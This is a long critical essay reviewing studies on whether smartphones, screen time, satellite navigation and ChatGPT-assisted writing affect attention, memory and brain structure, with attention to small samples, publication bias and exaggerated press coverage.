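Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023), in *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?*, combined 43 results from 22 studies and found that smartphones lowered performance by an average of 0.14 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.24). The effect was 0.23 for memory and 0.07 for attention, though the attention result was not statistically significant. On tests of general performance, people did slightly better with a phone, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. They concluded that their analysis essentially confirmed the brain drain effect.

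That conclusion is too generous, because the researchers combined studies of phones in use with studies of phones that were merely present. People who use a phone during a task may well do worse at it, but that isn't evidence that an untouched phone has the same effect. The effect also varied by region, which the researchers could not explain. It was 0.39 in Asian studies but a statistically insignificant 0.03 in North American ones, even though the original experiments took place in the United States.

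*The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions* (Hartanto, Lua and colleagues, 2024) included only experiments on the presence of a phone. It combined 166 results from 33 studies with 5,866 participants and found an average harm of 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significant. The confidence interval ran from a harm of 0.06 to a benefit of 0.01, so a large average effect is unlikely. The effect did not differ significantly with the phone's position (face up or face down) or with participants' average dependence on their phones.

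A defender of the original study could object that this average includes many tests that should show no effect. Ward's theory predicts no harm to sustained attention, for example, so including tests of it pulls the average towards zero. The operation span task is a fairer test of the theory, and there Hartanto and colleagues found a significant effect of 0.13 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person without a phone nearby would outscore a randomly chosen person with one about 54 per cent of the time.

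But the operation span results showed signs of publication bias. If researchers tend not to publish small studies that find nothing, the small studies that do appear will show larger effects than the big ones. Hartanto and colleagues found this pattern, and when they corrected for it, the effect shrank to 0.04 and was no longer significant. Such corrections are rough, especially with only eight studies, so the true effect could be somewhat larger or zero.

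Parry (2024), in *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?*, ran six analyses for different mental abilities, with 7,093 participants in all. Only working memory showed a significant effect, and it was smaller than expected from the theory. Parry warned that most of the studies had too little statistical power, and that their methods varied too much, to support or refute the hypothesis with much confidence. Ward told Scientific American that Parry's results reinforced the idea that phones interfere with working memory more than with other abilities.

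So the three analyses agree more than their conclusions suggest. If the brain drain effect exists, it is a small effect on working memory, and the evidence for it is weak.

Some schools in France and the United States have banned phones partly because of this research, according to Hartanto and colleagues. In *Does the mere presence of smartphones impact cognition*, le Roux, Parry and Feldman (2025) tested the idea in two South African high schools, with 195 boys at one and 115 girls at the other. Teachers gave their classes 20 minutes to solve 20 matrix problems. The study found no clear evidence that a phone on the desk did any harm. In some comparisons pupils did slightly worse with the phone in their schoolbag and slightly better with it on the teacher's desk, but these differences were not consistent.

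However, the school experiments mostly compared phones on the desk with phones in the schoolbag, and the original study didn't find a significant difference between the desk and a pocket or bag either. Only 25 of the girls gave their phones to the teacher, and those phones stayed in the classroom. The experiments are therefore a weak test of sending phones out of the room.

A phone that buzzes, or that a pupil is looking at under the desk, is a more plausible distraction than one that is switched off, and gives schools a better reason to restrict phones. Ward and colleagues cite research in which students who used mobile devices while learning new material understood less of it, and an experiment in which just noticing a missed call or message made people worse at a task that needed sustained attention.

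### Doing several things at once

Phones also make it easy to use two media at once, for example by texting while watching television. Researchers call this media multitasking. In 2014 Loh and Kanai linked heavy media multitasking to less grey matter in one region of the brain.

A link like this can't show which came first. Years of switching between screens might have reduced the grey matter, or people whose brains already differed in that region might find it harder to focus on one thing and so reach for the phone during a film. As with the jugglers, less grey matter doesn't necessarily mean less ability.

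### Two weeks without mobile internet

In a randomised trial, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, including Ward, tested how using phones less affects people's attention (*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, 2025). They recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada, with an average age of 32, who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call and text, and they could go online on a laptop or tablet.

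The researchers randomly assigned participants to block the internet for either the first two weeks or the second two. The second group served as a comparison for the first, then had the same treatment. Everyone took the tests at the start, after two weeks and after four.

The test of sustained attention lasted five minutes. People saw a stream of pictures and had to press a key for each city, which was nine pictures in ten, but not for a mountain. It is a dull task, and anyone whose mind wanders will press for a mountain out of habit. The score, called d-prime, combines both kinds of mistake:

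d-prime = z(share of cities pressed) − z(share of mountains pressed)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 98 per cent becomes about 2.05.

In the group that blocked the internet first, the average score rose from 2.75 to 2.91. For someone who presses correctly for 98 per cent of cities, this would mean wrongly pressing for about 20 per cent of mountains, down from 24. The comparison group's score barely changed over the same two weeks (2.85 to 2.81), then rose to 3.00 once its own block began. This counts against the explanation that people simply improved with practice.

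Across both groups the effect was 0.23 (the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes). Castelo and colleagues compared it to reversing ten years of age-related decline, or to a quarter of the difference between healthy adults and those with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. These comparisons make a modest change sound dramatic. Only 58.5 per cent of participants improved, and 46 per cent of those who kept their mobile internet for the first two weeks also improved during that time.

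Compliance was poor. Of the 467 people who agreed to the block, 266 set it up and only 119, about a quarter of the 467, kept it active for at least 10 of the 14 days. Among people who sent in screenshots of their screen time, the first group's average daily use still fell from 314 minutes to 161.

The researchers were right not to exclude people for failing to comply, since those who manage two weeks without mobile internet are probably unusual. But some people dropped out, and the main attention result comes from the 244 who validly completed the attention test all three times. Those who stayed to the end began with better attention than those who left, so the result may not apply to people who find it hardest to concentrate.

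Among people who complied with the block, the effect on attention was 0.26, barely larger than the 0.23 for all participants. If blocking the internet was what helped, those who complied should have gained considerably more than people who kept turning it back on. Castelo and colleagues suggest that using the phone less may be enough. That could be right, but people may also have tried harder on the second test because they expected to do better. They knew the study was about smartphones and well-being, and 83 per cent had said at the start that they were motivated to cut down.

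Expectations may have affected how participants described themselves. The comparison group reported fewer lapses of attention after the first two weeks, even though their phones had worked normally and their test scores had not improved. The attention test is harder to influence than a questionnaire, but people can still put more effort into it. Castelo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose comparing the block with another treatment that participants also expect to help.

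It is also unclear how long the improvement lasts. Two weeks after the first group got mobile internet back, its average score had slipped from 2.91 to 2.85, more than a third of the gain, although a drop of that size could easily be chance. The researchers report that mood and mental health were still significantly better than at the start, but they do not report this for attention. Participants had also not fully returned to their old habits, as they were still using their phones less than before, at 265 minutes a day.

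If the improvement is real, it is evidence that phones affect concentration, but also evidence against permanent damage. Most of these people had presumably owned smartphones for years, and their attention improved within two weeks of using them less. Castelo and colleagues suggest that with fewer distractions people may get more practice at focusing on one thing, which is close to Carr's argument about reading.

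Some loss could still remain. A person whose attention had declined a great deal over ten years might recover only a little of it in two weeks, and the trial had no comparison with similar people who had never owned a smartphone. A longer block would help to settle this, if enough people would keep it on. If their scores kept rising for months, that would mean two weeks was too short to undo the phone's effect. If the scores levelled off, the trial alone still could not show whether people had recovered completely.

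## Brain scans of children who use screens

To learn what years of screen use do to a growing brain, researchers have to follow children over time, which a two-week trial with adults can't do. The largest project of this kind is the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study in the United States, which began in 2016 and recruited 11,878 children aged nine and ten at 21 sites. Researchers scan the children every two years and test their thinking, and families answer questions about mental health and home life. The children also estimate how many hours a day they spend on television, online videos, games, texting, social media and video calls.

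### A thinner cortex on television

In December 2018 the programme 60 Minutes broadcast early results from 4,500 of the children. The transcript, CBS News' *Groundbreaking study examines effects of screen time on kids*, reports significant differences in the brains of some children who used phones, tablets and video games for more than seven hours a day. Red patches on the images marked "premature thinning" of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Gaya Dowling of the National Institutes of Health, which runs the study, said the cortex normally thins as children grow up, but this was happening a little earlier than researchers expected. She didn't know whether screens had caused the early thinning or whether it was bad.

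Children who spent over two hours a day on screens scored lower on tests of thinking and language. The programme spent less time on this result, though parents might care about it more.

Some of the coverage dropped Dowling's doubts. CBS News' *New Study Confirms Screen Time Affects Brains Of Children*, a local story, first said that screen time "directly impacts brain development", then quoted her saying that nobody yet knew whether this was bad. BNN Bloomberg first ran Bloomberg's report as *Screen time changes structure of kids brains, 60 Minutes says*. Bloomberg then issued a correction, which Daily Maverick ran as *Screen Time May Change Kids' Brains, `60 Minutes' Says*. Even "may change" overstated the evidence, because the researchers had scanned each child only once.

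### Why a thinner cortex is not damage

The cortex thins in nearly everyone from late childhood through adolescence, according to *Mapping the structure and microstructure of the adolescent brain* (Dick, Hagler and colleagues, 2026), a review by ABCD researchers. The review describes an analysis of 6,323 children scanned twice between the ages of 9 and 13, which found thinning across much of the brain. Some of this is probably the brain removing connections it doesn't use. Some may not be a loss of tissue, because as nerve fibres gain more fatty insulation, the border between grey and white matter shifts on the scan and the cortex looks thinner. A child whose cortex has thinned more than those of other children her age may therefore be further along in normal development rather than harmed.

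Very rapid thinning could still be a bad sign, since some research links it to psychiatric problems. But the evidence of harm would then be the psychiatric problems rather than the thinning itself. Takeuchi's team had treated extra grey matter in heavy television viewers as a bad sign, while 60 Minutes hinted that a thinner cortex was one too.

Early puberty may explain a link between screen use and early thinning, even if screens don't cause the thinning. Dick and colleagues describe research in which girls who were further into puberty at the first scan showed slightly more thinning over the next two years than their age alone would predict. Girls who mature early may also start texting and using social media early. Restlessness could affect the results too, because head movement distorts scans and restless children may spend more time on screens.

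*Screen media activity and brain structure in youth* (Paulus, Squeglia and colleagues, 2019) analysed scans of 4,277 children from the first release of ABCD data. The study used a method that finds measurements that rise and fall together, in this case hours on various screens and the thickness, volume and folding of the cortex. Four of the patterns it found involved screen use, and some but not all of these went with more aggression and rule-breaking and with lower scores on tests of knowledge and problem-solving. None went with more anxiety or depression. The largest of these links was about 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.5 points on an IQ scale.

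Paulus and two co-authors later described the results in *Screen Media Activity in Youth* (Psychiatric Times, 2021). The screen patterns were most strongly related to the visual parts of the brain, which looked more mature in children who watched and played a lot. They wrote that they could not draw conclusions about cause from a single scan per child. In an announcement on Newswise, Paulus also reported that children who favoured social media over other screens tended to be more physically active, argue less with their families and sleep better.

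### Forty-seven preschoolers

A much smaller study of younger children is also often cited as evidence of harm. In 2020 John Hutton and colleagues at Cincinnati Children's Hospital reported on 47 children aged three to five. Parents answered a questionnaire about their child's screen use, including its content and hours. The researchers examined the children's white matter with the same water-tracking form of MRI that Dong's laboratory used in its study of search training. In children with higher screen scores, water moved less consistently in one direction along tracts involved in language and early reading. These children also did worse on tests of vocabulary, early literacy and naming objects quickly.

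Hutton and colleagues adjusted the scan results for age and household income, but adjusted the test results in their abstract only for age. Even families with the same income may differ a great deal in how much the parents talk and read to their children, which could affect both a child's vocabulary and how often the television is on. In one ABCD analysis that Dick and colleagues describe, family background (income, parents' education and race or ethnicity) accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the variation in test scores that brain structure had seemed to predict.

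Hutton's team reported an association, and *Prolonged Screen Exposure During COVID-19* accurately describes it as one. *The Relationship between Language and Technology*, a systematic review, states that the altered white matter leads to lower scores on language tests, which Hutton's cross-sectional study of 47 children can't establish.

The team's next study, *Associations between digital media use and brain surface structural measures* (2022), measured the cortex in preschoolers. The paper describes several findings as "unclear and/or speculative", but the hospital's own article, *Screen Usage Linked to Differences in Brain Structure in Young Children* (Cincinnati Children's), says the study suggests that digital media use "impacts development" of areas for attention, empathy and early reading.

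### Teenagers who keep checking

In 2023 Maria Maza and colleagues at the University of North Carolina published a study of 169 pupils from middle schools in a rural part of the state. They scanned the pupils with fMRI once a year for three years, starting at about age 12. During each scan, the pupils saw cues signalling that a smiling or angry face might follow. Among those who checked social media at least 15 times a day, the response to these cues grew over the years in several brain areas, including the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. The response declined among most of the others.

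Following the same children for three years gives better evidence than a single scan. But the habitual checkers' brain responses were already weaker than other pupils' at the first scan. The checking may have changed their brains, or children whose brains were developing differently may have been keener to check. Temperament, friends and family all affect how often a 12-year-old looks at a phone, and nobody assigned these pupils to check more or less often.

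It is also unclear which group was better off, because the study did not show that a stronger response to a coming smile makes anyone's life worse. Maza said in the university's announcement that a stronger response might encourage compulsive use of social media or help teenagers cope with an increasingly digital world.

The New York Times reported fairly cautiously that social media use was "linked" to brain changes in teenagers. Some scientific reviews have been no more careful. *Navigating the Algorithm* says the study suggests that habitual checking "may modify" the brain's sensitivity to social rewards, though it adds that other research found no effect on brain organisation. *Parenting Style and Social Media* cites the study among evidence that long exposure to social media "can alter" the course of brain development.

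### Following thousands of children

The other research mentioned in *Navigating the Algorithm* probably includes *Impact of digital screen media activity on functional brain organization* (Miller, Mills and colleagues, 2023). This study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers knew the results. The researchers used resting fMRI scans of 7,809 ABCD children to measure connectivity within and between brain networks. The children reported an average of 26.5 hours of screen time a week.

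Miller and colleagues found two patterns that combined screen use with brain connectivity. When they repeated the analysis on scans taken two years later, one pattern was absent and the other only partly reappeared. The patterns also did not improve predictions for nine of ten measures of thinking and mental health. For the tenth, vocabulary, they raised the share of variation that the model explained from 18.4 to 18.7 per cent.

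The researchers then examined about 4,000 children with good scans at both ages and found no significant link between screen time and how their brain networks had developed. They concluded that screens were unlikely to have affected brain organisation over the two years. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the network scores were unstable. For two of the four network scores, a child's first score explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the second, and that much noise could easily hide a small effect.

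Newer analyses have found only tiny links. *Association of screen time with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder symptoms and their development* (Shou, Yamashita and Mizuno, 2025) tested whether screen time at nine or ten predicted changes in the brain and in attention over the next two years. It adjusted for puberty, sleep, income and parents' education. Of 68 areas of cortex, three were thinner than expected in children who had used screens more. Children who used screens three hours a day more than average had a cortex about 0.03 standard deviations thinner in those areas.

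The same three hours predicted a score about 0.16 points higher on a scale of attention problems, where the average child scored 53. As with television and attention, children who were becoming more restless may have sought out screens.

Shou and colleagues also tested whether the brain differences could explain the attention problems, which most studies of screens and the brain do not do. At the first visit, total cortical volume accounted for roughly 1 per cent of the link between screen time and symptoms. The three thinner areas accounted for essentially none of the link between screen time and the change in symptoms over two years, so these scans do not show how screens might worsen children's attention.

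Atalay, Newman and Druzgal (2026), in *Screen Time Is Associated with Altered Neural Maturation*, used ABCD scans from two ages, with 2,666 children scanned at both. In the 13 brain regions they chose, screen time had no significant link with the density of grey matter. They did find links with screen time when they used a newer analysis of water movement. They had predicted a smaller rise in the signal from nerve fibres in heavy users, but heavy users had a stronger signal in six regions.

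The paper interprets the results as faster development in areas linked to reward and partly slower development in areas linked to self-control, and suggests that screens either over-stimulate or under-stimulate particular networks. A theory that allows for both is very hard to disprove. The paper acknowledges that it can't establish cause, yet states that screen time "had powerful effects" on brain tissue. It reports no test of how well the children could think.

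In a 2026 study of 7,614 ABCD children, Jason Nagata and colleagues found that those who spent more time on social media had a thinner cortex in many areas. Dolan (2026), in *More time spent on social media*, reports that the differences were similar in size to those associated with watching television or reading books. Nagata told Dolan that a thinner cortex is "not necessarily something that is bad" and that a single scan could not show whether the thinner cortex or the social media use came first. NDTV nevertheless presented the link as causal in its headline, *Study reveals how time spent on social media affects brain*.

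### Why small studies find big links

*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used data on about 50,000 people, from ABCD and two other large projects, and found that brain measures are hardly related to mental abilities and symptoms. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Dick and colleagues report that the typical correlation is about 0.01 in studies large enough to detect weak relations, and that even the largest correlations rarely exceed 0.16. At 0.01, a child who is above average on the brain measure has a 50.3 per cent chance of being above average on a test of mental ability.

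Small studies regularly report much larger correlations, and an example shows why. Suppose the true correlation between screen time and some brain measure is 0.05, and many teams each test 47 children. Each team's result will vary by chance, depending on which children take part. With 47 children, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 in either direction to be statistically significant. So every team that gets a significant result will report a correlation almost six times as strong as the true one, or stronger.

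Only about one team in 16 will get a significant result, and about one in six of those will get the direction of the link wrong. If the other 15 teams don't publish, readers will see only an exaggerated result. With 4,000 children, a correlation of 0.03 is enough for significance. Nearly nine teams in ten would then detect the link, and most of their estimates would be about right.

Hutton's result could still be real, because Marek and colleagues studied older children and adults, and links in three-year-olds could be stronger. But the true link is probably smaller than Hutton reported, and Shou and colleagues cite a larger study that found no significant relation between screen time and white matter.

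Miller's team had decided in advance that correlations below 0.20 were too small to deserve much discussion. By the same arithmetic, almost no link between the brain and behaviour would reach that threshold, so falling short of it is weak evidence that screens are harmless. The patterns' failure to predict how the children were doing is stronger evidence.

### When fewer people are enough

Not every brain study needs thousands of people. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) argue in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, a reply to Marek, that models combining signals from many brain areas can give repeatable results with far fewer. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) found in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that studies that scan the same people repeatedly tend to find larger effects relative to the noise, although much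 of their evidence concerned the effects of age.

Comparing people with themselves helps because brains differ much more between people than they do from one month to the next. Suppose a brain measure has a standard deviation of 10 points across children, but only 2 points across repeated scans of the same child, and that a month without screens changes it by 1 point. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, researchers comparing one group that gave up screens with another that didn't would need about 3,100 children. If they scanned every child after a normal month and again after a month without screens, they would need about 65. (Half the children should have the screen-free month first, so that getting used to the scanner doesn't look like an effect of giving up screens.)

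Maza's study gets only part of this benefit. It scanned the same pupils repeatedly, but its main result still compares pupils who checked social media a lot with pupils who didn't. To compare each pupil with themselves, the researchers would have had to change how often the pupils checked.

### What parents can learn without a scanner

The only evidence for claims that screens thin the cortex, weaken preschoolers' white matter or make teenagers' brains more sensitive to social rewards comes from brain scans. Tests, questionnaires and sleep data are more useful for everyday decisions about children and screens.

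*Digital media exposure and pediatric health*, a set of recommendations from the Italian Society of Pediatrics, cites a Canadian study of 18-month-olds. Each extra half-hour a day on mobile devices was associated with more than double the odds of a parent-reported speech delay. Parents who talk less to their toddlers may also hand them a phone more often, so device use may not fully explain the delays.

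Other studies have tested memory. *Associations of adolescent social media use trajectories with spatial and verbal memory* (2026) followed 7,528 ABCD children for two years. Children who started with low social media use and increased it scored 1.38 points lower on the first part of a word-learning test than those who used little or none, after adjustment for earlier scores and family background. HealthDay's *Increasing social media use in early teen years tied to cognitive performance* (2025) reports a similar result from 6,554 children in the same project, so the two analyses are not independent. Neither can prove that social media caused the lower scores, but a lower memory score is bad in itself, unlike a thinner cortex.

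The evidence about sleep is probably the most useful. *Leveraging big data for causal understanding in mental health* reports that ABCD children aged 11 and 12 who used screens at bedtime had more disturbed sleep. The Psychiatric Times article lists links between heavier screen use and shorter sleep, insomnia and taking longer to fall asleep. Some children surely pick up a phone because they can't sleep, though. Parents can get some idea of which comes first by keeping the phone out of the bedroom for a few weeks.

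## Satellite navigation and the hippocampus

Biology gives a better reason to expect an effect from satellite navigation than from any other technology that people have accused of harming the brain. People rely on the hippocampus, a curved structure deep inside each side of the brain, to remember where places are and to form new memories. There is good evidence that years of studying streets can change it. If drivers use a satnav (a GPS device or phone app that tells them where to turn) instead of finding their own way, the hippocampus might suffer.

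Journalists were drawing this conclusion by 2010. Big Think's *G.P.S. Is Rotting Your Brain* reported that keen GPS users had a higher risk of memory problems, and ArtsJournal's *Will Depending On GPS Use Make Part Of Our Brains Atrophy?* (2010) passed on a warning that the hippocampus could shrink. But the research they described compared two ways of navigating a virtual maze. Some people worked out where things were, while others learned a response to each junction, such as turning left. The articles called the second method "GPS-like", although a person who has never owned a satnav can use it.

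### Learning 25,000 streets

To get a licence, a London taxi driver has to memorise about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station, and thousands of places of interest. Learning all this, known as "the Knowledge", usually takes three to four years.

In 2000 Eleanor Maguire and colleagues compared brain scans of licensed London taxi drivers with scans of similar men who did not drive taxis. The study included only 16 drivers, who had an average of 14.3 years' experience, according to Memory Key's *Latest London taxi driver study shows brain changes driven by learning* (2012). The drivers had more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus and less at the front. *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain*, a review, notes that both differences were greater in men who had driven taxis for longer.

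To test whether driving all day in London traffic is enough to change the brain, Maguire's team later compared taxi drivers with London bus drivers, who spend as long at the wheel but follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers still had more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus.

But the comparison with bus drivers can't show whether the difference in the hippocampus came before or after the taxi drivers learned the streets. Men with an unusual hippocampus might be good at learning streets and therefore more likely to pass the exams. Even the link with years of experience could arise this way, if drivers who found the work hard left early.

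Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, dealt with this objection by scanning 79 trainees before they learned the streets. Three to four years later, they rescanned 39 who had qualified and 20 who had not, along with 31 men who had never trained. The three groups had not differed in their brains, memory or IQ at the start, so an unusual hippocampus could not have helped the successful trainees qualify. By the end, grey matter had increased at the back of the hippocampus in the men who qualified and had not measurably changed in the others.

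This is much better evidence that learning caused the difference, although nobody assigned the men at random to pass or fail. Those who qualified had studied for about 35 hours a week, twice as long as those who failed, and Woollett and Maguire suggest that genes may also have made the successful men's brains more changeable. The paper reports a separate test of growth for each group, and because only 20 of the men scanned had failed, the scans may have missed a little growth in some of those men.

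### Whether a larger hippocampus is better

The taxi driver studies found that extraordinary training adds grey matter. They did not test whether people without that training lose any by following directions, and such people can't lose the grey matter that the training adds. But *How GPS Weakens Memory*, in Scientific American, cites the taxi drivers in support of the popular conclusion, under the heading "If we don't use it, we lose it".

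The men who failed are closer to ordinary drivers. Based on their average hours and months of training, they had each studied for about 2,600 hours, compared with about 5,800 for the men who qualified. They had also learned a lot, since they were better than the untrained men at judging which London landmarks were close together. Yet their scans showed no significant change. If that much study leaves no visible trace in the hippocampus, it would be surprising if relying on a phone for directions left one.

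The extra grey matter also seems to come with poorer memory for some kinds of new information. The newly qualified drivers were worse than the untrained men at redrawing a complicated figure after half an hour. *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, an earlier comparison, found that taxi drivers remembered fewer newly learned word pairs than other men did. Woollett and Maguire also mention retired drivers, whose brains and memory, including memory for new figures, appeared to have returned towards normal. That fits the idea that the brain changes again when people stop navigating for a living.

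Among people who are not taxi drivers, hippocampal size is a poor predictor of navigation ability. Weisberg, Newcombe and Chatterjee (2019) found no link between the two in 90 young adults. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* describes their study as a repeat of a smaller one that had the same result. A weak link remains possible, because a correlation below about 0.2 would not have been significant in a sample of 90.

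Other studies have found links using different measures. *An association between human hippocampal volume and topographical memory* (2012) linked hippocampal volume to how well healthy young adults recognised a place from its layout. Brunec, Robin and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive mapping style relates to posterior–anterior hippocampal volume ratio*, found that people who said they relied more on a mental map had a larger back part of the hippocampus relative to the front. This finding concerns how people say they navigate, so it doesn't show that they navigate better. Because the results are so mixed, a slightly smaller hippocampus in satnav users would not be enough to conclude that they had become worse at finding their way.

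### Following directions in Soho

The best-known evidence about following directions comes from *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future* (Javadi, Emo and colleagues, 2017). The researchers gave 24 people a week to study the streets of Soho in central London, took them on a two-hour tour and scanned them with fMRI the next day. In the scanner, the volunteers watched ten films of walks through the area. In five films, they had to choose the quickest way to a destination at each junction, and in the other five, the researchers told them which button to press.

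When the volunteers found their own way, activity at the back of the right hippocampus rose as they entered a street with more connecting streets than the last one, and fell as they entered one with fewer. The researchers suggest that the hippocampus was calling up the possible routes. When the volunteers followed instructions, activity did not measurably vary with the number of connecting streets.

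The university's press release, which Medical Xpress published as *Satnavs 'switch off' parts of the brain* (2017), suggested that parts of the brain shut down when people use a satnav. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to how receiving navigation directions impacts on the brain*, Dean Burnett, a neuroscientist at Cardiff University, objected that the hippocampus is always active, and that switching it off for even a few seconds can cause lasting damage, as in a stroke. Satnavs only prevent the extra activity involved in finding one's own way. In the same collection, Christopher Connolly of the University of Dundee criticised the "highly dubious extrapolation" that people should limit themselves to five minutes of satnav a day.

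The Washington Post's *Ditch the GPS. It's ruining your brain* used the study to support a much stronger claim. It contrasted people guided by directions with people who "navigated without the device", but the study involved no device, and the same 24 people did both tasks. Their hippocampi responded in the films where they had to navigate, so a few minutes of following instructions had saved them effort without making them unable to navigate. This counts against the headline, though the experiment did not test what years of following instructions would do.

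The finding may not apply to journeys through unfamiliar places, where people most need a satnav. When the researchers showed the films to a separate group who did not know Soho, these viewers could not reliably tell when the number of connecting streets had changed. A driver in an unfamiliar city has no memory of the side streets to recall, with or without a satnav.

### Thirteen drivers, three years later

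*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) reports tests of whether years of satnav use weaken navigation. The participants, 50 regular drivers in Montreal aged 19 to 35, did the tests without a satnav. In one test, they learned which of two neighbouring paths in a virtual maze led to a hidden object. The researchers then paired each path with its neighbour on the other side. A driver who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids" would now go wrong, but one who had learned where the path lay in the landscape would still find the object.

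Drivers who had used GPS for more hours in their lives did slightly worse on the first round of new pairs. The correlation was −0.22, so GPS use accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. These drivers also drew less accurate maps of another maze and noticed fewer landmarks. But the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. In an ordinary two-sided test of 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. The researchers also compared three measures of GPS habits with 11 measures of navigation, and only nine of the 33 correlations were significant even with one-sided tests.

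About three years later, the researchers invited everyone back, and 13 people came. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on the second round of new pairs, with a correlation of −0.68 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.91 to −0.10). On the first round, the correlation was only 0.05. Small groups easily produce large correlations by chance, as in brain scan studies of children and screens.

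People who are bad at finding their way have good reason to use a satnav, so poor navigation could cause GPS use. Dahmani and Bohbot thought this unlikely because heavy GPS users did not rate their own sense of direction as worse. But in this study, those ratings were a poor measure of ability. Drivers who rated their sense of direction highly made more mistakes on the second round of new pairs. Among the 13 who returned, the confidence interval for the link between GPS use and changes in these ratings ran from −0.92 to 0.98, nearly the whole range a correlation can take, so the result can't rule out a strong positive or a strong negative link.

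Dahmani and Bohbot cautioned against strong conclusions, though their title states cause and effect. They did not scan anyone's brain, but inferred from how heavy GPS users solved the mazes that they may rely less on the hippocampus. But in ZDNET's *Worried about dementia?*, a writer who was giving up GPS for a road atlas called the study "emphatic in its finding".

### A route not learned, a skill lost, a brain damaged

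Claims that satnavs ruin the brain mix up several kinds of harm, each of which could happen without the others. A driver who follows directions may not learn the route. Over the years, the driver may get worse at finding the way unaided, or a young driver may never become good at it. The hippocampus may also shrink or become diseased.

People plausibly learn less about a route when they follow directions. In an experiment that Dahmani and Bohbot describe, people who walked six routes with GPS were worse at drawing them afterwards than people whom a guide had first led along them. *Active navigation enhances children’s spatial but not episodic memory* (Wathiyage Don, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a map game for children aged four to ten. Children who controlled the route remembered its length better, but not its number of corners or the events in the game.

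Experiments with adults have had mixed results. *GPS use and navigation ability*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, lists six that compared GPS with a map, a compass, asking for directions or no help. GPS users learned less about the area in two of these experiments, did better on at least one measure in two, and did neither better nor worse in two. In one of the experiments where they learned less, they also made fewer wrong turns.

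The average correlation between GPS use and knowledge of an area was −0.18. With a correlation of that size, someone who uses GPS more than average has about a 44 per cent chance of knowing an area better than average. The correlation combines experiments in which people used GPS while learning a route with surveys of people's habits, so we can't tell from it whether people lost a skill or just didn't learn a route. The average correlation between GPS use and success at finding the way was 0.07, which was not significant. Most of the wayfinding experiments tested people while they still had GPS, so they couldn't detect a loss of unaided skill.

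The evidence that people lose the skill is weaker. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered studies of 249 people, in which those who depended more on GPS navigated worse in an objective test. But we would expect people who get lost easily to depend more on GPS. PsyPost's *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* reports that Yavuz and colleagues found no link between GPS use and navigation skill in an American sample.

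An experiment can avoid this problem by giving people a satnav. To test whether GPS use affects the brain's connectivity, Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) had 17 people use glasses with built-in GPS for three months and compared them with 16 others. They scanned everyone before and after, but tests of navigation are more relevant here, and Miola and colleagues report that the glasses did not affect performance on them. The study was small, Miola and colleagues rated its risk of bias as high, and three months may be too short to show an effect.

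More recent trials have mostly added practice instead. In *Virtual Reality-Based Orienteering Training Improves Spatial Memory in College Students* (2026), students who had trouble navigating improved after training. Training might also help drivers whose navigation skills have weakened to recover them, though nobody in the trial had lost a skill through using a satnav.

Young people who have always had a satnav might never have learned to find their way without one. He, Protzko and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,065 adults for *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?* and considered the results consistent with this worry. However, participants rated their own sense of direction, and younger adults have also had fewer years to practise. A fairer test would randomly assign new drivers to use a satnav or a map for a year, then ask all of them to find their way around an unfamiliar town without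 either.

The claim about shrinkage and disease fails at the first of the four steps, because none of these studies found that satnav users' brains had shrunk. The worry is understandable because, as *SPACE*, a 2026 study of older adults, points out, shrinkage of the hippocampus is a hallmark of dementia. But grey matter that comes and goes with a taxi driver's career is different from brain tissue that a disease is destroying. If researchers do link satnavs to dementia, the dementia may have come first, since Alzheimer's disease affects spatial memory early and people who get lost may turn to a satnav.

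Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues tested 895 drivers, average age 71, for *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025). Those who used a satnav more often rated their own sense of direction lower, but did no worse on tests of memory and orientation. Satnav users drove about 6,900 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for the others. Among poor navigators, too, those with a satnav were more mobile. An older person who gets lost easily and gives up the satnav to protect the hippocampus might end up staying at home more.

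## The EEG study of essay writing with ChatGPT

Failing to learn a route while following a satnav is different from becoming worse at finding the way. The same distinction matters for the best-known study of chatbots and the brain, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The paper reported that people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had weaker EEG connectivity than people who wrote without help, and struggled to quote what they had just written. When some of them later wrote without ChatGPT, their brains still showed signs of "under-engagement". The paper called the supposed accumulating harm "cognitive debt".

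### An hour of writing over four months

The study had 54 participants, aged 18 to 39, from universities around Boston. The researchers split them into three groups of 18, of which one wrote with ChatGPT, one could use a search engine, and one had no tool. In each session, participants had 20 minutes to write an essay on one of three topics from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They wore a headset with 32 electrodes while they wrote, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Teachers and an AI program marked the essays.

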